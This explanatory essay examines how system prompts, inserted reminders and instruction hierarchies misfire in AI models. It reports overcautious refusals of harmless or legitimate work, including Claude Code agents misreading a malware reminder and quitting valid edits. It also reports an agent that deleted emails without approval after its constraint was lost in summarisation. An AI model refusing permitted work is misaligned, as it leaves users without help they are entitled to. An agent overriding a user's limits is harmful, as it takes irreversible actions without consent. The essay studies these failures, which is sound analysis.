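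This result suggests that writing out the missing conditions may do little to prevent misfires. One likely reason is that the added conditions gave the models little new information. They used phrases such as "clearly harmful", and a model that wrongly judges a request harmful will also misjudge whether the condition applies.

Models may also have become readier to refuse partly because the longer prompts mentioned refusal. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", but in seven of the eight families at least one of the prompts with a fallback does. Even the longer versions of the prompts that prioritised direct answers include a clause about refusing harmful requests. Most of the fallbacks were mild, such as asking a question when the user's intent was unclear. A rule to refuse whenever in doubt would probably lower c further.

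Formal drafting doesn't seem to help much either. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave AI agents security tasks with restrictions such as "do not create a new account". Some agents received a short, casual message, and others received a formal brief with separate sections for what was in and out of scope. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they broke the restrictions.

A fallback instruction can work well when the text the model reads plainly states whether its condition is met. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that uses official weather alerts to advise people. For locations with no active alert, one sentence in its prompt told the model to say so briefly and not invent urgency. In 32 such cases, the model reported some level of danger 28 times with a neutral prompt, 10 times with that sentence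 added, and never with the assistant's full prompt.

The full prompt didn't achieve this by playing down real danger, since the model never denied the danger under either prompt when an alert was active. An empty list of alerts is easy to recognise, so the instruction could affect cases without alerts and leave the others alone.

Removing the sentence from the full prompt caused only one false alarm. Other parts of the prompt evidently had much the same effect, so a company that tested the sentence only by removing it would have concluded that it did almost nothing. The study is small, and Fadurudeen both built the assistant and rated its answers, but the false alarms were counted by a fixed rule.

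In another test in the same study, Fadurudeen hid the alerts from the model, which then gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases. When the model was also instructed to tell users that it couldn't see live alerts, it gave false reassurance in 31 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The instruction couldn't supply the missing information, and the model mostly didn't mention that the information was missing.

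### Caution lines on different models

The harm a cautionary instruction does depends heavily on how cautious the model already is. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three safety prompts on eight small models, using pairs of questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture someone against their will and how to capture precious moments on a family trip.

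Without a safety prompt, an early Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions. Adding Llama 2's official safety prompt cut this to 20% and raised refusals of harmless questions from 0% to 5%, a tradeoff most companies would accept. Llama 2's own chat model already refused every harmful question without the prompt, so adding it only raised refusals of harmless questions, from 4% to 21%.

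These models are old, but newer ones can show the same side effect. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a system prompt about considering potential harm made models safer but also raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 2.3% to 13.3%.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on the open model Qwen3-8B, ranging from one that put helpfulness above safety to one that was only the request in the paper's title. When the prompt emphasised safety, the model refused more harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. The model did not always refuse, even when the prompt asked it to refuse everything.

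A prompt that earlier researchers had designed to reduce unnecessary refusals increased them in two of three models. On three sets of harmless questions, it raised Llama 3's average refusal rate from 32.6% to 46.4% and Qwen3's from 14.8% to 22.7%, while Gemma 2's fell slightly, from 41.2% to 39.9%. All three models still refused about 99% of malicious requests.

For Llama 3, the formulas above give a d' of about 2.9 without the prompt and 2.3 with it. The prompt did more than shift the model's bias, because it made Llama 3 refuse slightly fewer malicious requests and many more harmless ones. A company can't assume that an instruction will push a model in the intended direction.

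Qi and colleagues make use of the push towards refusal by running the model with and without the instruction to refuse and comparing the probabilities of the next word. On a malicious request, both runs tend to favour the same refusing words, and the method makes those words more likely. On a harmless request, the runs usually differ, and the method makes refusing words less likely. Across three models, refusals of harmless questions fell from 29.5% to 19.2%, while refusals of malicious ones stayed above 99%. A company can't achieve this improvement just by editing a line of text, because it requires software that compares the two runs.

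### What changes inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also looked at the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably separate them further. It moved both groups in similar directions, generally towards the region where the model refuses, which is what we would expect if the prompt changed the model's response bias.

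In a larger study, *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much of the network different instructions affect. They gave 17 open models 100 general questions under 20 system prompts and compared each layer's activity with and without the prompt. Their score is 1 when the relationships among the tokens are the same in both runs, and they counted a layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95.

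In the 14 smaller models, persona instructions altered 50% of layers on average and format instructions altered 45%. Restricting the model to a field such as cardiology altered 26%. Safety instructions altered only 7%, close to the 5% for minimal prompts such as "You are an AI." Prompt length didn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. The pattern also held in two models with about 70 billion parameters, where persona instructions altered 82% and 33% of layers and safety instructions 9% and 5%.

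Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the activity at any layer, with an average accuracy of 98%, so the instruction had certainly reached the whole network. But a small measured change in the network need not mean a small change in behaviour, since Usama and Chang themselves cite research in which a single direction in a network's activity controlled refusal.

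The score could miss a change in bias almost entirely, because its calculation starts by subtracting the average activity across all the tokens in the text. If a prompt shifted every token's activity equally far in the same direction, the subtraction would cancel the shift and the score would still be exactly 1. The low figure for safety instructions is therefore compatible with the general shift towards refusal that Zheng and colleagues found, but doesn't confirm it.

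None of the study's questions was meant to be harmful, so there was nothing to refuse under the safety instructions, and whoever wrote those instructions would want them to change very little. The study also provides no way to distinguish a useful change from a damaging one. To check that the altered layers affected the output, Usama and Chang measured how much code appeared in answers to ten programming questions, which provides little evidence about refusals.

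They also found that "You have no restrictions" altered the same layers as the safety instructions, and by almost the same amount. The score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so this result doesn't show that the model responds to both in the same way. A push towards refusal and an equal push away from it could get the same score.

The results for personas and formats are more relevant to misfires because these instructions changed how the models processed ordinary questions of every kind, including factual ones. This makes it more plausible that a line about style, such as Claude Code's word limits, can affect the substance of an answer, though the study didn't check whether answers got worse. The share of altered layers, averaged over all 20 prompts, also varied by model, from 4% in the smallest Qwen model to 69% in OLMo 2, so a line that is harmless on one model may not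 be on another.

### Assistants restricted to one subject

Many companies use a system prompt to turn a general model into an assistant for one purpose, such as answering a bank's customers. The prompt may include a rule to refuse off-topic questions. This rule misfires when it leads the assistant to refuse a question that belongs to its job. If the assistant answers an off-topic question, it has failed to follow the rule, which is a different problem.

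*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in 21 such assistants. Each had a detailed prompt that listed what it should and shouldn't handle, gave examples and supplied a standard reply for off-topic requests. The researchers asked each assistant 50 questions within its subject and 3,351 unrelated exam questions. They also had a language model disguise the exam questions as requests within the assistant's subject.

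Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models of 2025, accepted 99.8% of the questions within its subject and refused about 95% of off-topic questions, whether or not they were disguised as relevant. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions but only 63% of the disguised ones. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 70% and 4%. Some of these failures are debatable, since a bank might not mind its assistant solving an algebra problem presented as a question about a loan.

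Reasoning before answering raised one Qwen3 model's refusal rate on disguised questions from 24% to 93%, but lowered another's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 97% to 38%.

Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after the user's question, telling the model to "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". The table shows the reminder's effect on five models. The d' values were calculated from Lei and colleagues' results using Gupta and Tanwisuth's formula, with disguised off-topic questions replacing harmful requests and on-topic questions replacing harmless ones.

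| Model | Refused within its subject | Refused when off-topic and disguised | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% → 1.7% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 0.9 → 3.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.4% → 13.8% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 0.3 → 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.8% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 43.4% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% → 62.9% | 18.2% → 69.3% | −0.3 → 0.2 |

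The reminder mainly made GPT-5 and Gemini Flash-Lite more willing to refuse. Flash-Lite refused far more of the disguised questions, but it also refused 43% of the people it was supposed to help. The same one-sentence reminder made Llama and Qwen3 much better at telling disguised questions from legitimate ones.

Prompts can therefore help a model tell requests apart. They did so more here than in the safety experiments, perhaps because the boundary was of a different kind. A model learns a good deal about which requests are harmful during training, so a line about caution adds little. But the fact that this assistant handles only banking is in the system prompt, not the training, and a reminder can improve the model's judgement by making it use that fact.

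Describing the boundary in more detail had a similar effect, but models also accepted fewer questions within their subject. When Lei and colleagues expanded their prompts from one paragraph to eight, the Mistral model's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 7% to 77%, while its acceptance rate for questions within its subject fell from 91% to 72%. That acceptance rate fell by three to six percentage points for the other four models tested.

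A company could also check whether each request is within the assistant's subject before the assistant answers, instead of leaving that decision to the prompt. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activity can reliably show that a request is outside that subject. If it can, software could reject the request or send it to a different assistant, and the prompt would need less text about refusing.

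## Policy text inserted during a conversation

Inserted policy text is an instruction that the product gives the model after a particular event, such as the model opening a file. Users often can't see this text.

### What triggers an insertion

Claude Code relies heavily on this method. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list that the software company Piebald extracts from each release, contained more than 70 such reminders in June 2026. If the model opens an empty file, for example, Claude Code inserts a reminder that the file exists but is empty. It also inserts reminders when the user selects lines in an editor or another program changes a file.

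Reminders like these are unlikely to misfire, because the event that triggers them is the situation they describe. Software can easily check whether a file is empty, but not whether it is malicious or whether a user is losing touch with reality. A company that wants to give instructions about those situations has to choose an event that software can detect and hope that it coincides with the situation. The event is a crude stand-in, much as "dogs" stands in for "animals that will bother the customers" on Schauer's restaurant sign.

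Inserted text should in principle affect fewer requests than a system prompt does, but a badly chosen trigger removes that advantage. For example, a reminder tied to file reads reaches nearly every user of a coding tool, because almost every coding session involves reading files.

Inserted text can also repeat. A system prompt appears once in the context window, but a reminder tied to file reads appears again with each file, and the earlier copies usually remain.

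The position of the text matters too. A reminder typically comes at the end of a file or of the user's latest message, close to where the model starts writing. Lei and colleagues made some models much better at recognising off-topic questions by adding a reminder after the question, but this placement also puts the company's words right beside the user's material. To keep the two apart, Claude Code's system prompt tells the model that tagged reminders contain information from the system and "bear no direct relation" to the particular file or message around them, according to *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the prompt posted online.

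### The malware reminder in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code added a four-sentence reminder about malware whenever the model read a file. The first sentence told the model to consider whether the file was malware. The second told it that it could and should analyse malware. The third was "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." The fourth allowed it to keep analysing existing code, writing reports and answering questions about what the code did.

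In April, a user reported on GitHub that three of five agents working in parallel had refused to edit legitimate code. The main session, which had started those agents, interpreted the rule as being about malware.

Three refusals from five agents don't show how often this happened, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But at least one other user reported the same problem in *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the GitHub report. This user was on Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agents. After each file read, the agent spent time and tokens checking the code, concluded that it wasn't malware, decided that the reminder still forbade any changes, and quit, and Anthropic charged for those sessions.

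"The code" in the third sentence is a case of specification ambiguity, since it could mean the malware mentioned just before it (the narrow reading) or whatever is in the file (the broad reading). The word "but" supports the narrow reading because it connects the refusal to the sentence about malware. So does the instruction to check each file, since checking would be pointless if the model had to refuse whatever it found. But the last sentence supports the broad reading, because it mentions "existing code" without mentioning malware and lists what the model may still do, as though editing were always forbidden. The reminder's position also encourages the broad reading, because the nearest code is the file directly above.

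The system prompt of Claude Code 0.2.9, an early version, required the model to refuse if the files seemed related to malicious code. The later malware reminder puts the check in one sentence and the refusal in another, without the word "if" or anything else to make the refusal depend on the check.

People who know what the reminder is for may not notice the gap. The April edition of *Claude Code System Prompts* summarises it as instructions for "analyzing malware without improving or augmenting it", which is the narrow reading. The reminder's author presumably read it the same way.

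The model may have interpreted the rule better in the main session because that session contained the user's own requests and the work done so far. An agent started from that session often receives only a short description of its task, so reminders would make up a larger share of what the agent reads. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. It also covers only how the agents interpreted the rule, not why they ranked the reminder above their task, which depends on how companies train models to prioritize instructions.

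Repeating the reminder may have made the problem worse. If a model misreads it 4.5% of the time, and each reading is independent, an agent that opens 20 files has a 60% chance of misreading it at least once. Real readings aren't independent, because a model that has settled on one interpretation will probably stick to it. Still, a reminder that models nearly always understand can stop many agents if they read it often enough.

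### Repairing the malware reminder

The most direct repair is to put the condition first: "If this file is malware, you may analyse it but must not improve it. Otherwise, continue with the task." Gupta and Tanwisuth found that spelling out conditions in cautionary prompts had little effect on how well models separated harmful requests from harmless ones. But the agents on the managed service had correctly judged the code to be harmless and applied the rule anyway, so a clearer sentence should help.

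Clearer wording wouldn't resolve every case. A commenter in *Regression* wanted Claude Code to write tests containing mild exploits, which developers use to find weaknesses in their own software, and complained that the tool's restrictions interfered with making code secure. Such tests resemble malware, so the rule would need an exception for defensive work.

Inserting the reminder once per session instead of with every file read would use fewer tokens. The user who reported the problem estimated the reminder at about 400 tokens, but *Claude Code System Prompts* gives a count of 87. At that length, 200 file reads would add 17,400 tokens, compared with 80,000 on the user's estimate. The model's reasoning about each file uses additional tokens. One commenter guessed that a meaningful check of every file would at least double the processing.

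A single copy of the reminder would give the model fewer opportunities to misread the rule. But the wording would be just as ambiguous, and a misreading at the start could affect the whole session. The reminder would also be far back in the context by the time the model opened its fiftieth file, which might be the malicious one.

Anthropic could also delete the reminder and rely on the model's training and the system prompt. It's hard to know how much protection this would remove, because the users who complained couldn't count how often the reminder had stopped someone from improving real malware. One of them told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped checking. This helps honest users, but if it works reliably, the reminder does little to stop a malware author who lies.

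Another commenter suggested a design that would avoid the misreading. The product would ask the model to check the file for malware and, if the model found none, rewind the conversation to before that request. The model would then edit the file without a refusal rule in its context. The design would still use extra processing. It is similar to the separate relevance check that Sun and colleagues tested on Wikipedia's policy.

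The record of Anthropic's response is incomplete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, said that, as he understood it, a bug in some deployments had made the reminder appear in many unnecessary places, and Anthropic had since fixed it. The GitHub report called the problem a regression, meaning a fault that returns after a repair. The reminder was still in version 2.1.114 in mid-April, and Anthropic's *Changelog* lists only a fix for an unrelated crash in that version. Anthropic traced that spring's complaints about the quality of Claude Code to three other changes.

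By June 22, the reminder no longer appeared on Piebald's list. This is good evidence that Anthropic had removed it from the program, although Anthropic's servers could add similar text that would not appear on the list.

The incident also shows a problem with incentives. Customers who pay by the token are charged for text that they didn't write and may not know about, and they also bear the loss when it makes an agent give up. A commenter compared the reminder to an insurance policy that protects Anthropic at its users' expense. Anthropic loses something when customers leave, but only the customers are billed for each insertion.

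### Claude's long-conversation reminder

In 2025, Anthropic began adding a much longer reminder to users' messages in long conversations with Claude. Copies that users posted run to about 500 words. The reminder tells Claude not to open a response with praise for the user's question or idea, and to avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one. It tells Claude to break character in roleplay if the user seems confused about what Claude is. It also tells Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality", to avoid reinforcing related beliefs, and to share its concerns openly.

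The reminder addressed a serious risk. The press was reporting cases of what it called "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seemed to reinforce a user's delusions, and some reports linked chatbots to violence, self-harm and suicide. A model that agrees with everything could be dangerous to a user in that state. The reminder's author evidently expected such problems to develop gradually, since the instruction is to stay vigilant even when a conversation starts with "seemingly harmless thinking".

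Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the Spanish-language page of its published prompts for that model, describes a more general purpose for the reminder, which is to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. The page doesn't specify how long a conversation must be before the reminder begins.

Length is a sensible trigger for that purpose, because models follow earlier instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. But it is a poor indicator of psychosis, because a user who spends an afternoon editing a novel with Claude can have as long a conversation as one who is developing a delusion.

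This matters most for the parts of the reminder that have no condition. The passage about mental health begins with "If Claude notices signs", so a model with good judgement can decide that it doesn't apply to the novelist. But the instruction to critically evaluate "any theories, claims, and ideas presented to it" has no such condition and, taken literally, covers the novelist's idea for the next chapter.

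Users complained that Claude became cold and suspicious partway through a conversation. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* compares the reminder to telling an employee to stop being friendly to a customer, watch for signs of problems and stop saying positive things about the customer's order. Some users could see the reminder's sentences in the reasoning Claude displays before it answers. A person who had shown no sign of illness could therefore read Claude's reasoning about whether they were psychotic.

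Some of these changes may have had other causes. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a post on a blog for people who use chatbots as companions, notes that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 contains much the same passage about mania and psychosis as the reminder, so Claude reads it before any reminder arrives. Long conversations can also change a model's behaviour without a reminder, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that Claude might be telling users to go to sleep because its context window was nearly full. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to run the same long conversations with and without the reminder.

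Anthropic's later prompts address some of the complaints. The Opus 4.5 prompt tells Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and to continue normally if it isn't. This makes every line of the reminder conditional, although the model still has to judge relevance. The prompt also states that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. This exception matters because a reminder to criticise users' ideas will probably cause more disagreements.

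The same prompt includes most of the reminder's wellbeing rules from the first message, along with an instruction to take a "consistent approach of care" throughout. Claude's tone should change less abruptly as a result. The prompt omits the order to critically evaluate every idea and the ban on opening with praise. Because the reminder is a separate text, this omission isn't evidence that Anthropic also removed those lines from it.

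Anthropic also promises Claude that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions. This is a sensible defence against forgery, since users who forge a reminder would usually want fewer restrictions. But it means that if a reminder adds a restriction in the wrong conversation, Anthropic can't send another to lift it.

### Protecting a few users at a cost to many

Whether the long-conversation reminder is worth having depends partly on how many of the people who receive it need it. Let p be the share of long conversations in which the user is at risk, B the average benefit of the reminder to such a user, and C its average cost to everyone else. The reminder does more good than harm if

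pB > (1 − p)C

If one long conversation in 200 involves a user at risk, B has to be more than 199 times C. That may well be true, since a colder reply does little harm and preventing a suicide does enormous good. But B is an average, so it depends on how often the reminder changes what happens to someone at risk, which is unknown. The reminder could even harm some of them, if a sudden change in tone makes them feel accused and they stop listening.

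A better trigger would make the reminder much easier to justify. If a classifier chose conversations in which one user in five was at risk, B would have to be only four times C. But the classifier would miss some at-risk users whom a length threshold would have caught, and those errors could be the most serious.

In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's rules for users in mental distress were clumsy but better than no protection. He would have objected to many of the details if Anthropic had adopted them, on the grounds that Claude could do better and had more to lose.

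The reminder's passage on mental health is the easiest part to justify, because it applies only under a certain condition and concerns the worst outcomes. The instruction for Claude to criticise every idea is much harder to justify. It helps when the user's idea is a delusion, but it also affects everyone else who talks long enough to receive the reminder.

### Rules lost when a conversation is summarised

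Long sessions can also cause the opposite failure, in which a rule disappears while it still applies. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, many products use a process called compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the conversation. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model no longer has any record of it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to constraints that users set, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The idea came from an incident in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails.

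In the first experiment, an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user told it not to act until instructed. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted message asked the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

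The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary had kept the constraint, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) in which the summary had dropped it. In one of those 75, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent still had the same summary, which may still have described the wrong task.

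Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, research sessions and records of agents using tools. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but it kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the type of conversation and the summarising instructions. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

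Summarising instructions usually require the goal, the current state of the work and the next steps. A constraint such as "show me the draft first" falls into none of these categories, and the task still makes sense without it. A summary that omits it can therefore look complete, and the agent can carry on with nothing to alert the user that the constraint is missing.

Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarisation. Most summarising models kept a constraint more often if it came near the end of the conversation, although this didn't hold for the records of agents using tools. Emphatic wording also helped. Calling the constraint important and stating that it applied for the rest of the session raised one model's retention from 9% to 24%. Summarising earlier made a bigger difference, with retention reaching about 90% for some models at 10,000 tokens. But a product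 that summarises earlier has to do it more often, and each summary may lose information.

The best remedy was to store constraints separately from the summary. A small model read each of the user's messages, copied any constraint into a list, and added the list to the context after compaction. The list captured more than 90% of constraints in all three types of conversation. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

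Text that a product inserts partway through a conversation could disappear in the same way, although the study tested users' constraints rather than companies' rules. A system prompt is usually safer because the product supplies it again after compaction. A reminder that arrives with every file will return with the next file, but one that arrives only once may not return, so a company that chose this repair for the malware reminder would need to insert it again after each compaction. Claude Code already does this for some instructions. Piebald's list includes a reminder that restores skills (sets of instructions for particular tasks) after compaction, with a warning not to repeat their setup steps.

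A separate list of constraints could also cause misfires. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that adds constraints to the list as they appear, but a constraint lasts only until the user withdraws it or the work it covers is finished. A product would also need a reliable way to remove constraints. Otherwise, an agent might keep refusing to delete emails after the user had approved the deletions.

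## How priority rules treat a badly scoped instruction

A user who has told an agent not to delete any emails can later withdraw that rule. The user usually can't withdraw a rule that came from the company, because companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among sources of instructions. The hierarchy determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict, but not whether whoever wrote that instruction meant it to apply to the current request.

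### How models learn the order

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the hierarchy in 2024. The early work was mainly about security. A model that gives every sentence in its context equal weight may obey a stranger's email as readily as its developer, so researchers wrote synthetic attacks and fine-tuned models on examples of the right response. Later methods include a reinforcement-learning dataset of hierarchy tasks and a change to the model's input that marks which segment each token came from, which gives the model a label for rank that language models normally lack.

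*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary conflicts between instructions, with no attacker involved. In its main example, a system prompt requires all output to be in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, but a user asks for a nappy advert in plain text.

Their software first splits the context into single instructions and labels each with its rank. A classifier compares every pair and records a conflict only if the two contradict each other. A solver, which is a program that searches for the best combination within a set of constraints, then decides which instructions to keep. Each instruction has a weight:

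w = B^(K − A)

Here A is 0 for a system instruction, 1 for a user's and 2 for anything else, K is a constant for the depth of the hierarchy, and B is a large number. With B = 100 and K = 2, a system instruction weighs 10,000, a user's weighs 100 and a line of product information weighs 1. The solver keeps the set with the highest total weight in which no two items contradict each other. In the example, it drops the request for plain text and keeps everything else, so the user gets an advert in JSON.

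Running a solver on every request adds delay, so Yang and colleagues also trained models to make the same choices without one. They used a language model to write contexts around requests from an existing dataset, some with compatible instructions and some with conflicting ones. For each context, they paired a response that followed the higher-ranked instruction with one that followed the overruled instruction, and trained the models to prefer the first.

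In every conflict in that training data, the higher-ranked instruction is the right one to follow. The data contains no cases where the model should set aside a system instruction because its author didn't think of requests like the user's.

### Priority and applicability

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, put the hierarchy into a formula. If I is the set of all instructions in the context, the set F that the model should follow is

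F = I \ {i : some j in I outranks i and conflicts with it}

Under this scheme, the model drops every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one and follows the rest. Nothing outranks the system prompt, so the model never drops a line from it, however badly that line fits the request.

The framework does address scope, but it does so before ranking instructions by priority. At that earlier step, the model decides whether a message contains an instruction at all, which depends on the rest of the context. Suppose someone emails to ask when a company's next model will come out. If the user wanted a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user told the agent to answer new emails, it has to reply, which may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details with outsiders. A model could treat a line of the system prompt the same way and conclude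 that it doesn't apply in the present case, but the ranking wouldn't help it decide.

A shop's developer writes "Always answer in JSON" because a program turns the output into product pages. Later the shop puts the same assistant, with the same prompt, behind a chat window. A customer gets a reply full of brackets and quotation marks and asks for plain text. The rule's wording covers this request but its purpose doesn't, since no program is reading the answer. Under a hierarchy that ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, the assistant refuses the customer, just as it would refuse an employee who asked for plain text while working on the product pages, where plain text would break the page.

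Stronger priority training helps with the employee but makes things worse for the customer, for whom the rule was never meant. Suppose the rule clashes with what a user wants 1,000 times, and in 100 of those cases the developer would have wanted the rule to give way. A model that follows the rule 60% of the time, without telling the two kinds of case apart, wrongly breaks it 360 times and wrongly follows it 60 times. If training raises the rate to 95%, the model wrongly breaks the rule only 45 times but wrongly follows it 95 times. Total errors fall from 420 to 140, so a company has good reason to train its models this way. On these assumptions, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the training is worthwhile as long as the rule should be followed in more than half of the clashes.

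The customer can try explaining that no program is reading the replies, but the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec gives a model some reason to ignore this. OpenAI (2025) told models not to let lower-ranked text influence how they interpret higher-ranked principles, and generally to refuse arguments about how higher-ranked instructions apply. This makes sense for the document's example of a maths tutor whose developer allows it to give only hints. A pupil tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, which is the situation the developer had in mind. Unlike the pupil, the shop's customer has a fair point, but both are asking a model to set aside a developer's rule on a user's word.

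Priority rules also don't help when a broad rule and the exception it needs have the same rank, as they do when a developer writes both into one system prompt. Yang and colleagues excluded same-rank conflicts from their study because they considered them relatively rare in practice, but Xie and colleagues found a few in the Model Spec.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 test

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst on rules about which software tools they could use. The average was 69.6% when the conflicting text arrived in a tool's output, but those scenarios mostly concern injected instructions rather than ordinary use.

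In one type of scenario, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks the model to say it. In a subtler version, the forbidden word is "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". The request is ordinary, and a developer who had banned the word might not mind the model using it here. The benchmark treats the ban as binding regardless, so a model passes only if it avoids the word.

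Some versions of the scenarios make the system prompt's rule stricter, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. The stricter wording improved compliance for some models. But a developer who adds such a sentence to a badly scoped rule also tells the model to ignore users who notice the problem.

The benchmark includes 365 controls without a conflict. In the system prompt controls, the rule stays in place and the user asks for something compatible with it. These controls could detect one kind of misfire, where a model stretches a rule beyond its wording. For example, a model that refuses to discuss shoe sizes because a rule forbids discussing competitors should fail the control. The controls can't detect an over-inclusive rule, because then the request does conflict with the rule's wording.

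Kariyappa and Suh studied why models break the hierarchy. They took 541 conflicts over matters such as capital letters and the number of bullet points, and placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting request. When a model responded wrongly, an evaluator read its written reasoning to find its first mistake. The model might have missed the relevant instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision but failed to carry it out.

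All three models tested (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) tended to break the rules more often as the gap grew. With no gap, Qwen mostly recognised both instructions but resolved the conflict wrongly. With longer gaps, its failures came increasingly from missing the system instruction. Gemma's failures shifted in the same direction, though it failed less often. These diagnoses are useful to a company whose model ignores a good rule. But a model can pass every stage, finding the instruction, ranking it correctly and obeying it, and still give a response that the instruction's author would reject.

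A smaller experiment in the same study shows that the purpose of the rule matters a great deal. The system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one exchange between the two instructions, but never when there were eight. Yet it answered correctly almost every time the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted or whether a reply broke the rule.

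The researchers built two monitors that use that ability. One checks the conversation for conflicts while the main model is writing. If it finds a conflict, the system throws away the draft, inserts a warning and starts again. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-ranked instruction. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better monitor cut breaches of ordinary rules by 81% to 99%.

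If the developer's staff can read only English, the French replies were failures and the monitor corrects them. If the developer wanted a formal tone and wrote "English" without thinking about other languages, the developer may have preferred many of the French replies, and the monitor would replace those with worse ones. The experiment counts every French reply as a breach. Neither monitor checks whether the rule's author would want it enforced in the case at hand. A company could add that check, since finding the conflict is evidently the easy part.

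According to Kariyappa and Suh, four other benchmarks (IHEval, IH-Challenge, HieraBench and ManyIH-Bench) work on the same principle. They present instructions that agree or conflict, and they score whether the response followed the right one. As described, none tests what a model does with a higher-ranked instruction in a case its author never meant it to cover. Lei and colleagues' test of single-subject assistants comes closer because it counted refusals of questions that were part of the assistant's job, but its prompt listed what was in scope.

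A direct test would use pairs of conversations with the same rule and the same request, changing only a background fact that determines whether the rule's purpose applies. For example, the system prompt would say in one conversation that a program reads the output, and in the other that customers read it. To pass, a model would have to follow the JSON rule in the first conversation and ignore it in the second. A model that always obeyed the system prompt would score 50%, as would one that always obeyed the user.

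### OpenAI's rules for reading an instruction

Published specifications address instructions that fit a situation badly, but not through the ranking itself. To decide which instructions are "applicable" under the 2025 Model Spec, the model first gathers every instruction in the Spec and in the system, developer and user messages. It then discards any that conflict with the letter or implied intent of a higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message of equal rank has superseded, and any that seem mistaken.

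Conflict and supersession are grounds for setting an instruction aside only when another instruction overrides it. If a developer's rule is too broad but breaks none of OpenAI's, the model can set it aside only on suspicion of a mistake. To judge whether the rule is a mistake, the model should consider its wording, the intent behind it, the context, and the plausible goals of the developer, the user, third parties and OpenAI.

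OpenAI places as many of its own rules as it can at the lowest level, called guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Developers' rules don't work like this, because each instruction takes the rank of the message that contains it. A passing remark about tone therefore has the same authority as a rule about refunds. A developer who doesn't mind users changing the tone can add "unless the user asks otherwise" to the instruction.

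The Spec also covers cases where instructions are missing or unclear. If a user pastes in an error message without comment, the model should assume the user wants an explanation. If it can't tell what the user wants, it should give an answer that works under several interpretations or make a safe guess. It should also state its assumptions or ask a question where appropriate. An agent should be more cautious than a chatbot and limit the expected harm from mistakes it can't reverse.

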